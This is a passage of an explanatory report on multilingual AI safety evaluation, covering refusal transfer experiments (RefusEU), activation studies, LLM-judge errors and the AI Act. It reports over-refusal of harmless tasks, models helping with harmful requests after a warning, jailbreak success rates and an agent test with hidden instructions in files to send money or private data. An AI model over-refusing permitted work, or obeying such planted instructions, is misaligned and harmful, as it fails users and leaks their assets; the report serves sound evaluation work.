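For weaker models the suspicion is often justified. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) scored how harmful responses were on a scale up to 100. When Llama 3.1 8B did not refuse an adversarial prompt, its responses averaged 73 in English and 51 in other languages. The paper attributes this to less competent answers rather than safer behaviour. The test also cut off responses after a fixed number of tokens, the fragments of words that models process. Text in non-Latin scripts needs more tokens, so those answers were cut off earlier and had less room for harmful content.

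Poor language ability also affects replies to harmless requests. *TukaBench* (2026) compared English with six African languages and found that models often refused close to half of the harmless prompts, with no clear difference between English and the other languages. The languages differed more clearly in how often replies missed the point or made no sense, which was more common in the African languages. A test that recorded only refusals would not have shown this, and a useless answer in Maltese may be as frustrating as a refusal.

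Newer models should make this problem smaller, and some already refuse very consistently. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, GPT-5.4-mini refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of harmful requests in nine versions of a test that used English, Spanish and Chinese. Over-refusal has also become rare on ordinary medical questions. In *HealMed* (2026), GPT-4o declined 2.0% of such questions in Zulu, while the newer GPT-5.4 declined 0.06% across all nine languages and Gemini 3 Flash declined none. These questions were much less provocative than those in OR-Bench, so these rates can't be fairly compared with the 2024 refusal rates.

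Some recent models vary more by language. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested ten models in seven languages and let them use a tool before answering. Google's open model Gemma 4 31B answered between 1.7% and 24.5% of the harmful requests without using the tool, depending on the language, with the highest rate in Igbo, a Nigerian language. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 27B gave no harmful answers without the tool in any of the seven languages.

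Adding context to a request can also reveal differences between languages that the plain request doesn't. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested small models on OR-Bench prompts in French and German. Llama 3.1 8B refused 15% of the French prompts about violence and 13% of the German ones. When the researchers added a line presenting the request as part of a supreme court's work, refusals rose to 40% in French and 54% in German.

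## Experiments on whether refusal training carries over between languages

If a model trained in English to refuse harmful requests refuses nearly all of them in English tests, can its developer infer that it will refuse them in Estonian too? Comparing how finished models like GPT-4o behave in different languages doesn't settle this, because outsiders rarely know which languages the developer used for safety training. Some researchers have therefore done the safety training themselves.

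### Building RefusEU

Krasnodębska and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the question. Their RefusEU dataset is for both training and testing, and its 12 languages include Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian but not Estonian, Irish or Maltese.

The researchers combined 14 categories of harm, such as fraud and election crime, with ten styles, such as youth slang or a false claim of authority. They had language models write harmful requests directly in each language, so the Slovenian requests are not translations of the English ones. They kept a request only if it was in the right language and the guard models Llama Guard and PolyGuard both labelled it unsafe. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote a refusal to each request, and a version of the model without safeguards wrote a harmful answer.

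After more filtering, each language had 2,889 requests for training and 1,400 for testing. A researcher checked 100 examples per language and found that every refusal was valid, but the check used machine translations into English, so it would have missed unnatural Slovenian. The answers meant to be harmful were less reliable, with 96 of 100 dangerous in Polish but only 63 in Latvian.

### Preference training, step by step

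The training method, direct preference optimisation, uses these pairs of answers:

1. Take a harmful request, a refusal and a harmful answer.
2. Calculate how likely the model is to write each answer.
3. Adjust the model slightly so that the refusal becomes more likely relative to the harmful answer.
4. Move on to the next request, and go through the whole set three times.

In symbols, the training tries to make this number as small as possible:

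loss = −log σ(β[(log p(r) − log p₀(r)) − (log p(h) − log p₀(h))])

r is the refusal and h is the harmful answer. p is the probability that the model currently writes an answer, and p₀ is the probability that it did so before training. σ again gives a number between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls how close the model stays to its starting point.

Nothing in the formula refers to a language. A model that learns from English pairs to refuse requests for help with fraud may or may not refuse them in Slovenian.

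Krasnodębska and colleagues started with two versions of Llama 3.1 that no longer refused reliably, one with 8 billion parameters (8B) and one with 70 billion (70B). Before the new training, the 8B model gave harmful answers to 59% of the test requests on average, and the 70B model to 68%. The two guard models graded the answers, and GPT-4o-mini broke ties.

### English alone, or all twelve languages

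The table gives attack success rates after training, so lower is safer.

| Test language | 8B, English training | 8B, training in all 12 | 70B, English training | 70B, training in all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9% | 1.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| German | 1.7% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| Italian | 2.9% | 2.4% | 3.7% | 0.9% |
| French | 4.3% | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Spanish | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
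| Portuguese | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| Polish | 2.0% | 5.8% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Czech | 2.4% | 3.2% | 3.2% | 0.5% |
| Slovak | 3.6% | 9.2% | 13.5% | 0.7% |
| Slovenian | 2.1% | 1.8% | 19.8% | 1.5% |
| Lithuanian | 3.4% | 6.9% | 8.2% | 0.3% |
| Latvian | 6.2% | 8.9% | 7.5% | 1.1% |
| Average | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.1% | 0.5% |

After refusal training in English, the larger model gave almost no harmful answers in English, but it still gave them to one in five requests in Slovenian. Training in all 12 languages almost eliminated the harmful answers.

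The smaller model, with 8B parameters, does not show this pattern. In the paper's figures, its average was lower after English training than after training in all 12 languages, although NASK, the Polish institute behind the project, writes in its summary that training in all 12 gave the lowest average for both model sizes. English training also did better on RTP-LX, the toxicity benchmark, where the 8B model's rate was below 1% in Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

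The comparison also puts English-only training at a disadvantage, because the set with all 12 languages has 12 times as many pairs. Some of the 70B model's trouble in Slovenian may come from having too few training pairs in total. But quantity is probably not the whole explanation, because the 70B model still gave harmful answers to 11.1% of Slovenian requests when it was trained on the six larger languages (English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese), with six times as many pairs as for English alone. A better test would keep the total at 2,889 pairs and divide them among the 12 languages.

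### One training language at a time

The researchers also trained the 8B model separately in each language, always with the same number of pairs. The table shows some of the results.

| Training language | English | Slovenian | Lithuanian | Latvian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9% | 2.1% | 3.4% | 6.2% |
| French | 1.1% | 1.4% | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Portuguese | 5.3% | 16.2% | 20.9% | 26.1% |
| Polish | 12.0% | 3.6% | 14.7% | 19.6% |
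| Slovenian | 18.2% | 1.6% | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| Lithuanian | 26.6% | 16.4% | 5.0% | 13.8% |
| Latvian | 35.0% | 23.7% | 18.0% | 8.1% |

Refusal training in English made the model safer in Latvian than refusal training in Latvian did. Latvian training transferred poorly to English, and after it the model still gave harmful answers to 35% of English requests.

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that refusals carry over better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech. The results for the two Baltic languages, Lithuanian and Latvian, only partly fit this conclusion. Training in Lithuanian helped in Latvian more than training in Polish did, but less than training in English or French. Training in Latvian helped in Lithuanian slightly less than training in Slovenian did. Estonian is not related to Lithuanian or Latvian, and its larger relatives, Finnish and Hungarian, are not in RefusEU.

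### Refusals in the wrong language

As a side effect, English training made the 8B model less likely to reply in the language of the request. The share of replies in the right language fell from 87% to 44% for Slovenian, from 90% to 58% for Lithuanian and from 82% to 53% for Latvian. The 70B model still replied in the right language almost every time.

This may explain why English training seemed to carry over better in the smaller model. If it tends to switch to English when given a Slovenian request, it can use the refusals it learned in English. The larger model replies in Slovenian, so its refusals have to carry over to Slovenian. The researchers didn't test this explanation, but they found that making small models keep to the user's language can make them less safe.

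Similarly, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b had the lowest attack success rates of the ready-made models in the study, but it replied in Slovenian to only 6% of the Slovenian requests. It usually replied with a single English sentence saying that it couldn't help. That counts as safe on this test, but it would be a poor answer to a Slovenian teenager who had written about self-harm.

General knowledge hardly changed. On Global MMLU, the 70B model's score in Lithuanian fell from 61.3% to 60.6% after training in all 12 languages.

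Everyday usefulness seems to have fallen more. The researchers gave the models 50 harmless tasks per language, such as rephrasing a text or writing a polite request, and another language model rated each answer from 1 to 5 on how well it did the task. After training in all 12 languages, the 70B model's score fell from 3.7 to 2.7 in Slovenian and from 4.0 to 2.6 in Latvian. The preferred answer in every training pair was a refusal, so the model may have started refusing harmless tasks too. Krasnodębska and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal, and 50 tasks give only a rough score. Still, anyone who copies the method should include harmless requests.

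### Models as their developers released them

RefusEU also gives attack success rates for models with their developers' own safety training.

| Model | English | Slovenian | Lithuanian | Latvian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.0% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5% | 29.5% | 15.4% | 34.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.7% | 9.6% | 4.9% | 7.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.1% | 5.1% | 3.9% | 4.4% |
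| Mistral Small 24B | 5.4% | 14.8% | 8.1% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.7% | 23.4% | 22.3% | 20.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 37.6% | 42.5% | 28.1% | 31.7% |

The two Llama models are especially informative because Meta did not tune them for safety outside its eight supported languages, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Six of the 12 RefusEU languages are not among those eight. The 8B model gave harmful answers to about 2% of requests in the supported languages and about 20% in the other six, compared with about 2% and 5% for the 70B model. Meta's safety training carried over to the unsupported languages in both models, but much better in the larger one.

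Small differences between languages in this table need some caution, since the requests differ and the Slovenian ones may be harder. That can't explain why Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, which are half a percentage point apart in English, are 28 points apart on the same Slovenian requests.

### Recognising harm without refusing

A model might answer a harmful request in Swahili because it doesn't detect the harm, or because it detects the harm but doesn't refuse. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tried to distinguish between these two causes in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

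They grouped 23 languages by their share of Common Crawl, the web archive that Kanepajs and colleagues also used. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with a share above 1%, 78.9% in those between 0.1% and 1%, and 43.9% in those below 0.1%.

The researchers then examined the models' activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it reads. They averaged the activations separately for harmful and harmless requests in the ten languages with the most text. The difference between the two averages gives a scale of harmfulness on which a request in any language can be scored.

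This scale usually separated harmful requests from harmless ones even where the models failed to refuse, so the models seem to have had much of the information they needed but not used it. In most of the 23 languages, a randomly chosen harmful request had more than an 85% chance of scoring higher than a harmless one. But scores were lower overall in the languages with the least text, so harmful requests in those languages less often reached the level at which the models refuse.

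Other work also suggests that languages share mechanisms inside the model. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) argues for a common refusal signal. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) treats neurons that are active in both English and another language as a way to transfer safe behaviour between them. Its method still needs data in the other language, because it trains the model on translated examples.

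### What "under 10% of the English refusal signal" measures

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reach a gloomier conclusion about four African languages. They took the average difference between activations for harmful and harmless requests in English, e, and the same difference in another language, s. They then calculated how much of the English difference appears in the other language:

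retained signal = (e · s) ÷ (e · e) × 100%

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding the results. The figure is 100% if harmful requests in another language shift the activations as far in the English direction as harmful requests in English do. It is zero if they don't shift the activations in that direction, and negative if they shift them the opposite way.

| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
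|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 5.8% | −1.6% | −7.4% | 27.3% |
| Mistral | 3.7% | −0.6% | 2.1% | −7.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 8.6% | 1.0% | −1.2% | −1.1% |

Eleven of the 12 pairs are below 10%. The exception is Swahili in Llama, and native speakers who read the answers also found that Llama refused somewhat better in Swahili.

The 5.8% figure for Twi describes an average inside one layer of Llama. Like the other figures, it isn't a refusal rate, so it doesn't mean that Llama refuses 5.8% of harmful requests in Twi, or 5.8% as many as in English. Oppong and colleagues present the result as a correlation, not as proof of what causes the failures.

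The result conflicts less with that of Aziz and colleagues than it seems to. If harmful requests scored 100 points above harmless ones in English but only 5 points above them in Twi, Twi would retain 5% of the signal. The scale could still separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly if scores in Twi varied very little. This doesn't explain the negative figures, which mean that harmful requests scored slightly lower than harmless ones. Part of the reason may be that Aziz and colleagues built their scale from ten languages instead of English alone and examined different layers.

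### From Swahili to Slovenian

The figures for African languages are probably a poor guide to Slovenian. Slovenian, Lithuanian and Estonian fall just inside the middle group of Aziz and colleagues, based on the Common Crawl shares that Kanepajs and colleagues used. Models refused 78.9% of harmful requests in that group, which includes Greek. The lowest group consists of Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. Latvian is just below the cutoff for the middle group, and Irish and Maltese are far below it.

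The small models in the African study could also barely write some of the languages. Native speakers saw them repeat the question, switch language or insert Bible verses into answers in Twi. Amharic has its own script, and the models split it into so many fragments that this probably distorted the measurements. Slovenian uses the Latin alphabet, and a model can learn from larger related languages such as Polish and Czech. Oppong and colleagues included no language with a moderate amount of text, so their study can't show where between English and Twi the signal weakens.

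The results for African languages are more worrying for Maltese and Irish. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* reports that several studies attribute weak transfer mainly to how little of a language the model saw in its initial training, before any safety training. If that is right, adding ordinary Maltese text to the initial training may help more than adding a few thousand Maltese refusals to the safety training. But Maltese and Irish differ from Hausa in having translated EU law and different related languages, so testing them directly would be much better than extrapolating from Hausa.

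### How far one language predicts another

Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the gaps that Zhang and colleagues found for particular requests in particular languages. Disagreement between the models that graded the answers was also only weakly related to the gaps.

Culture may matter more. Speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali examined 30 well-translated requests with unusually large gaps and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a mention of the FBI or American social security numbers. Thirty hand-picked cases are too few to tell how much of the overall gap such mismatches explain. Large gaps were more common for requests about theft and weapons than for those about discrimination.

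The same study contains some of the best evidence that results in one language can predict those in another. The researchers left out one language at a time, fitted their formula for the chance of a safe answer to the rest, and predicted which answers in the missing language would be safe. In 87.5% of pairs of one safe and one unsafe answer, the formula gave the safe answer the higher chance of being safe. This figure measures how well the formula ranks answers, not how well it predicts the number of harmful ones. A model could give twice as many harmful answers in Estonian as predicted without changing the ranking.

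The answers also varied more between repeated attempts in languages with less text. A test that sends each Estonian request only once could therefore miss failures that a user would find by trying again.

### Can an English test replace an Estonian one?

The case for relying on transfer between languages is stronger than it looked in 2024. Refusal training in English carries over to other languages, often without any training examples in those languages. Filters may transfer too. *CREST* (2025) describes a filter trained on 13 languages with plenty of text and intended for use in 100. The gaps between languages are also smaller in larger models from the same family, at least for Llama and Qwen.

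Refusals probably carry over better in today's frontier models than in these experiments, because most of the models tested were small and open. The largest in RefusEU has 70 billion parameters and dates from 2024, and the African study used only models with 7 or 8 billion. Zhang and colleagues tested commercial models, but many were cheaper versions, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

A developer needs to know whether refusal training carried over to other languages in its own model, and an English score can't show that. After training in English, the 70B Llama scored almost perfectly in English but failed in a fifth of Slovenian cases. The 8B model had learned from the same English pairs and did well in Slovenian, so its results could not have predicted this. If transfer is good, a developer may not have to write Estonian training data, but it still needs to test the model in Estonian,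 which is much cheaper.

If a developer won't test every language, results in another small language are probably a better guide to the untested ones than results in English. For six of the seven ready-made models, all but Mistral Nemo, attack success rates in Slovenian and Latvian were within about five percentage points of each other, even though the languages are not closely related. A Latvian test might therefore reveal a good deal about how a model behaves in Estonian. It wouldn't fully replace an Estonian test, because the 70B model with English training gave harmful answers more than twice as often in Slovenian as in Latvian.

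## Tests written or graded by native speakers

The cheapest way to test a model in Estonian is to machine-translate a set of English requests, send them to the model and have another language model grade the answers. Nobody involved has to know Estonian, so nobody would notice if the requests or the grades were wrong.

### What a translated request leaves out

Some harmful requests exist in only one language. "Čefur" is a Slovenian slur for people from other parts of the former Yugoslavia. English has no equivalent, so a test translated from English won't show whether a model will write jokes about čefurji. Fraud differs by country too. A Lithuanian scammer might pose as Sodra, the national social insurance fund, and a translated request about the American tax authority doesn't test whether the model would help with that. Graders also need local knowledge, for example to tell whether a telephone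 number in an answer really belongs to an Estonian crisis line.

Even a faithfully translated prompt can call for a different response, because laws differ between countries. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), an industry paper on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, notes that the same answer can carry little risk in one setting and be dangerous in another. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by government AI safety institutes in which one prompt about infringing copyright concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The grader applied Canadian law, under which the poem's copyright had expired in 2016, so using it was not infringement. In the EU, copyright generally lasts 20 years longer.

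Small changes in wording also matter, as the mistranslated Latvian request showed. In the institutes' test, one English prompt asked the model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used "menyalin", which means "to copy".

### Ten languages, two of them official in the EU

Singapore's institute led this test, and Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK took part. They tested two open models from 2024, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.

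The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts, up to 699 per language. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, and included some harmless requests. An LLM judge graded the answers, and native speakers then graded them again. Where the two disagreed, the human grade counted. An answer was acceptable if it stayed relevant and didn't enable or encourage harm, whether or not it refused.

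On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Vij and colleagues don't say which model got which score. The better model stayed above 80% in every language, and the other stayed above 60%. Most languages scored slightly below English, except on privacy, where English was up to 14 points below the best other language.

The results for single languages vary a good deal by type of request:

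- In French, both models gave acceptable answers to over 90% of the prompts other than jailbreaks, and refused about 60% of all prompts. The average gap with English was only about one point.
- In Japanese, 80% of one model's answers and 93% of the other's were acceptable on 400 prompts about crime, privacy and intellectual property. The models refused 38% and 56% of them.
- In Mandarin, the models refused 44% and 23% of prompts from the same collection. On jailbreaks, about two-thirds of their answers were acceptable.

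Jailbreaks were the biggest problem. Against one model, they succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. Against the other, they succeeded 33% of the time in Japanese and 23% in English.

French and English were the only official EU languages in the test, although the EU took part. France's institute supplied the French analysis. The choice of languages depended partly on which ones the institutes' staff spoke, and Canada's institute covered Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. The EU was among the participants best placed to add Latvian or Maltese, because its institutions employ translators for all 24 official languages.

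### What the judge model missed

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), an early summary of the test, reports that the automated grades first looked fairly similar across languages. Human reviewers then found errors in several languages.

| Language | Answers on which the judge and native speakers disagreed |
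|---|---|
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

The amount of text available in a language doesn't explain this order. Japanese has far more text than Kiswahili, yet the judge did much worse in Japanese. A tester therefore can't use the amount of Estonian text to predict how well a judge will grade Estonian.

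These figures may be too low, because the human graders could see the judge's grades and may have deferred to them. Some languages had only one human grader. The French figure probably also includes disagreements about whether an answer was a refusal, since France's institute found 97% agreement on whether answers were acceptable.

The Japanese results show what kind of mistake the judge made.

| Japanese answers, 400 per model | Model 1 | Model 2 |
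|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to native speakers | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, also unacceptable according to the judge | 41 | 11 |
| Acceptable answers that the judge rejected | 0 | 0 |

The judge missed 59 of the 111 unacceptable answers. It would have given Model 1 a score of 90%, while the native speakers gave it 80%.

Across languages, disagreements most often arose when an answer began with a warning and then helped anyway. For example, when a French user asked how to take the security tag off a shirt, one model replied that doing so without the shop's permission was illegal and then listed several methods. The judge often treated the warning as enough. A test that only checks for a refusal at the start of an answer would make the same mistake.

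The judge also made the opposite error, missing refusals that didn't follow the English pattern. Farsi answers often explained first and declined later, perhaps because a blunt refusal can seem impolite, and the judge didn't detect refusals that came after the opening. It even classified a Kiswahili answer that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as not refusing.

A character's name could also change the grade. The judge accepted an English ballad about Caleb, a gunslinger who defends his town with illegal ammunition. It rejected the Farsi version, which gave him an Afghan name, for endorsing illegal weapons.

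### A later round, with AI agents

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a later joint test of agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. This round dropped Cantonese and Malay and added Hindi. The European Commission took part, but English and French were again the only official EU languages tested.

The institutes gave two agents 156 tasks per language on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send someone money or private data. Pass rates across languages ranged from about 33% to 57% for one agent and from 14% to 35% for the other. An agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or using a tool incorrectly, so the low rates partly reflect poor ability.

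Two judge models graded the agents. One disagreed with native speakers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. When they disagreed, both models were usually too lenient. These rates may partly reflect that agents' actions are harder to grade than chat answers. They may also reflect a change in method, since the organisers put the judges' grades on a separate sheet this time, which made the human graders less likely to copy them.

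The network has since renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its July 2026 guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tells testers to check an LLM judge against human grades on a representative sample. The guidance mostly covers tests of ability and leaves out refusal testing. Further guidance will give particular attention to agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

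### Local prompts in Bulgarian and German

The closest example to follow for a Slovenian or Estonian test is *Schützen*, the Bulgarian and German benchmark. Its developers started with Do-Not-Answer, an English collection of risky questions, and part of a Kazakh version. A student translated the questions, a second bilingual annotator checked them, and the team replaced foreign people, places and events with local ones. For example, a question about security at the Chinese company ZTE became one about Deutsche Telekom in German and Vivacom in Bulgarian. The team also wrote 315 new prompts per language on local subjects such as ethnic issues and disputed history.

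Each language has 3,978 prompts: 1,938 direct requests, 1,041 that hide their harmful purpose, and 999 harmless ones containing words such as "bomb". Twelve models answered every prompt, giving 47,736 responses per language.

Localising prompts makes them more realistic but harder to compare across languages. A question about the Great Chinese Famine became, in the German version, a question about whether the United States and Britain had financed Hitler's arms industry. The Bulgarian version is about the consequences of a letter from the 1876 uprising and could come from a school exam. If a model does worse on the German question, the language is probably not the cause. An Estonian test could reduce this problem by keeping a core of closely translated prompts and reporting results for the local ones separately.

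The annotators were native speakers of Bulgarian but not of German. One sample prompt calls Germans "hoch", a word for tall buildings, where a native speaker would write "groß".

### How *Schützen* graded the answers

Llama Guard 3, Meta's filter, first graded every response as safe or unsafe. GPT-4.1 then sorted the responses into six safe patterns, such as refusing or giving general information, and four unsafe ones, such as breaching privacy. The table shows the filter's results for the nine models tested in both languages.

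| Model | Unsafe in German | Unsafe in Bulgarian |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.48% | 0.60% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.68% | 0.75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.96% | 0.78% |
| EuroLLM-9B | 1.01% | 1.08% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.65% | 1.33% |
| GPT-4o | 2.61% | 2.56% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.38% | 3.59% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.16% | 9.13% |

Only the smaller Llama models did much worse in Bulgarian, which fits the earlier evidence that gaps between languages shrink as models grow. Among the models tested in one language, the German model LLaMmlein-7B gave the most unsafe answers, at 15.41%. The rate was 0.43% for BgGPT-27B, a Bulgarian model built on Google's Gemma 2. BgGPT's low rate is mildly encouraging for Slovenia's GaMS models, which were also made by further training Gemma.

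These rates are almost certainly too low by human standards. The filter agreed with human labels on 88.1% of 1,462 Bulgarian answers and 89.1% of 1,225 German ones, but people had labelled roughly nine in ten answers safe, so a filter that called everything safe would have agreed about as often. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that Llama Guard caught only about 7% of the Bulgarian answers that people considered unsafe, and about 18% of the German ones. GPT-4.1 would have caught roughly a quarter in each language.

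Part of the difference arises because the human graders also counted false or misleading information as unsafe, while Llama Guard does not check facts. Still, a Slovenian team copying *Schützen* should reuse its prompts but grade the answers differently.

In the paper's own figures, which cover six models in each language, every model had a lower unsafe rate on the local prompts than overall. Yet the paper concludes that most models did noticeably worse on the local prompts. Those prompts may have been easier, or weak grading may also explain the lower rates, since Llama Guard may not flag what Bulgarians find offensive.

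*Schützen* gives no over-refusal rate, even though it has 999 suitable prompts in each language. The researchers could calculate one from their existing labels, but it would be rough because GPT-4.1 chose the same pattern as the human graders only about half the time.

### How many prompts one more language needs

Suppose that a model gives harmless responses to 97% of harmful requests in Estonian. The 95% margin of error depends on the number of requests, n:

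margin = 1.96 × √(0.97 × 0.03 ÷ n)

Increasing the number of requests from 300 to 1,000 narrows the margin from about 1.9 percentage points to about 1.1.

Whether 300 requests are enough depends on how small a difference the tester wants to detect. NAAIMES recommends a power analysis, which calculates how many items a test needs to detect a difference of a given size. If the true rate is 97% in English and 90% in Estonian, 300 requests in each language have a better than 90% chance of showing a significant difference. For an 80% chance of distinguishing 97% from 95%, a tester would need about 1,500 in each. A small test can therefore find a serious failure in Estonian, but it can't show that the model is as safe in Estonian as in English.

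The margin is also valid only if the grades are right. For Model 1 in Japanese, the judge's score of 90% had a margin of about three points, but the native speakers' score was ten points lower, a difference that testing more requests would not have fixed.

### What it would cost

The next table estimates the cost of a test in a new language, using the hourly rates that Mustafa and Wu report for RTP-LX's translators, $19 to $54. The test would contain equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, so that it also measures over-refusal. The working speeds are assumptions.

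| Task | 300 harmful and 300 harmless | 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and localise machine translations, 20 an hour | 30 hours | 100 hours |
| Review by a second native speaker, 40 an hour | 15 hours | 50 hours |
| Grade one model's answers, 30 an hour | 20 hours | 67 hours |
| Total | 65 hours | 217 hours |
| Cost | $1,200–3,500 | $4,100–11,700 |

The larger test in all six smaller official languages would cost at most about $140,000, even if the work took twice as long. Running the model adds very little to that cost, as the 2024 test of all 24 official languages showed.

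A developer could reuse the prompts for later models if it kept them private so that they didn't end up in training data. It would then pay only to grade each new model's answers, at $1,300 to $3,600 per language for the larger test.

### Too few experts, or too few checks?

The shortage of suitable graders is a stronger objection to testing small languages than the cost. A grader needs to know both Maltese and chemistry to judge whether a Maltese answer about nerve agents is dangerous, and there may be only a handful of such people. Even the government institutes had trouble finding enough graders in languages with tens of millions of speakers.

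Answers on technical subjects can reasonably be graded in translation. A Maltese speaker can translate an answer about chemistry for a chemist to assess, because a chemical procedure means the same thing in both languages. Insults, threats and hints of suicide don't translate as well, but judging them mostly takes a native speaker with some training, and Malta has plenty of native speakers.

Singapore has shown that an organiser can recruit native speakers in large numbers. In late 2024, its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran a test in which participants wrote their own prompts to bring out stereotypes in English and regional languages. Over 350 people from nine Asian countries took part and drew out more than 1,000 stereotypes, according to the Frontier Model Forum. IMDA argues in its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* that no single organisation can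 cover so many languages and cultures. The next challenge, on data leaks, had over 80 participants from 14 countries, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). The EU could organise a similar test through universities in Tallinn, Ljubljana and Valletta.

Developers can also use fewer human hours by having a model grade every answer and a native speaker check a sample, but the sample has to include answers the model accepted. In the Japanese test, the judge rejected 52 of 800 answers (6.5%) and was right every time. Someone who checked only those would have found none of the judge's mistakes, which were all among the answers it accepted.

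If a native speaker had instead checked a random 200 of the 748 answers that the judge accepted, she would have found about 16 unacceptable ones, or 8%. That would have raised the estimated share of unacceptable answers among all 800 from 6.5% to 14%, almost exactly what the full human grading found. NAAIMES suggests a technique of this kind, called prediction-powered inference. The estimate has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, wider than full human grading would give, but the check takes less than seven hours at 30 answers an hour.

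## What the AI Act requires about language

The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, covers any company that offers AI systems or general-purpose models in the EU, wherever its headquarters are. No provision requires a provider to test refusal or over-refusal in Estonian, Maltese or any other particular language, including English. Such a requirement would hardly burden a frontier developer, since adding a language to a safety test costs a few thousand dollars. It is harder to tell whether one of the Act's general duties indirectly requires such testing.

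### Who has to do what

The Act has two layers of rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, decides which ones count. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, it looks for training that took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and an ability to generate images, video or any human language.

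Article 53 binds every GPAI provider. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, a provider must:

- document how it trained and tested the model, with the results, and give this to the AI Office on request;
- tell companies that build on the model enough to understand its capabilities and limitations;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

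Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that a provider can show compliance through an approved code of practice or by other adequate means.

Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate others. A common rule of thumb for estimating training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens. Meta trained the 70B version of Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens:

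6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6 × 10²⁴

Meta's 70B model is below the training-compute threshold, while the 405B version is above it. The 70B model did much worse in Slovenian than in English on RefusEU, but Article 55 does not require Meta to evaluate it in any language unless the Commission designates it as a model with systemic risk.

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models above the threshold to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Providers must also assess and reduce possible systemic risks "at Union level".

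### Where the word "language" appears

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the Act with the changes the EU made in July. In the Act's first 50 articles, five provisions mention language and none contains the word "linguistic". All five concern documents about high-risk systems, the Act's term for AI with sensitive uses such as marking exams or selecting job applicants.

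| Article | Document | Language |
|---|---|---|
| 21(1) | Evidence that a system complies | An official EU language that the member state indicates |
| 22(3) | Mandate of a foreign provider's representative in the EU | An official EU language that the authority indicates |
| 23(6) | An importer's evidence that a system complies | One that the authorities easily understand |
| 44(1) | Certificates from testing bodies | One that the authorities where the body is based easily understand |
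| 47(2) | Declaration that a system complies | One that the authorities in each country of sale easily understand |

An authority in Valletta could therefore insist on Maltese paperwork for a system that nobody had tested in Maltese.

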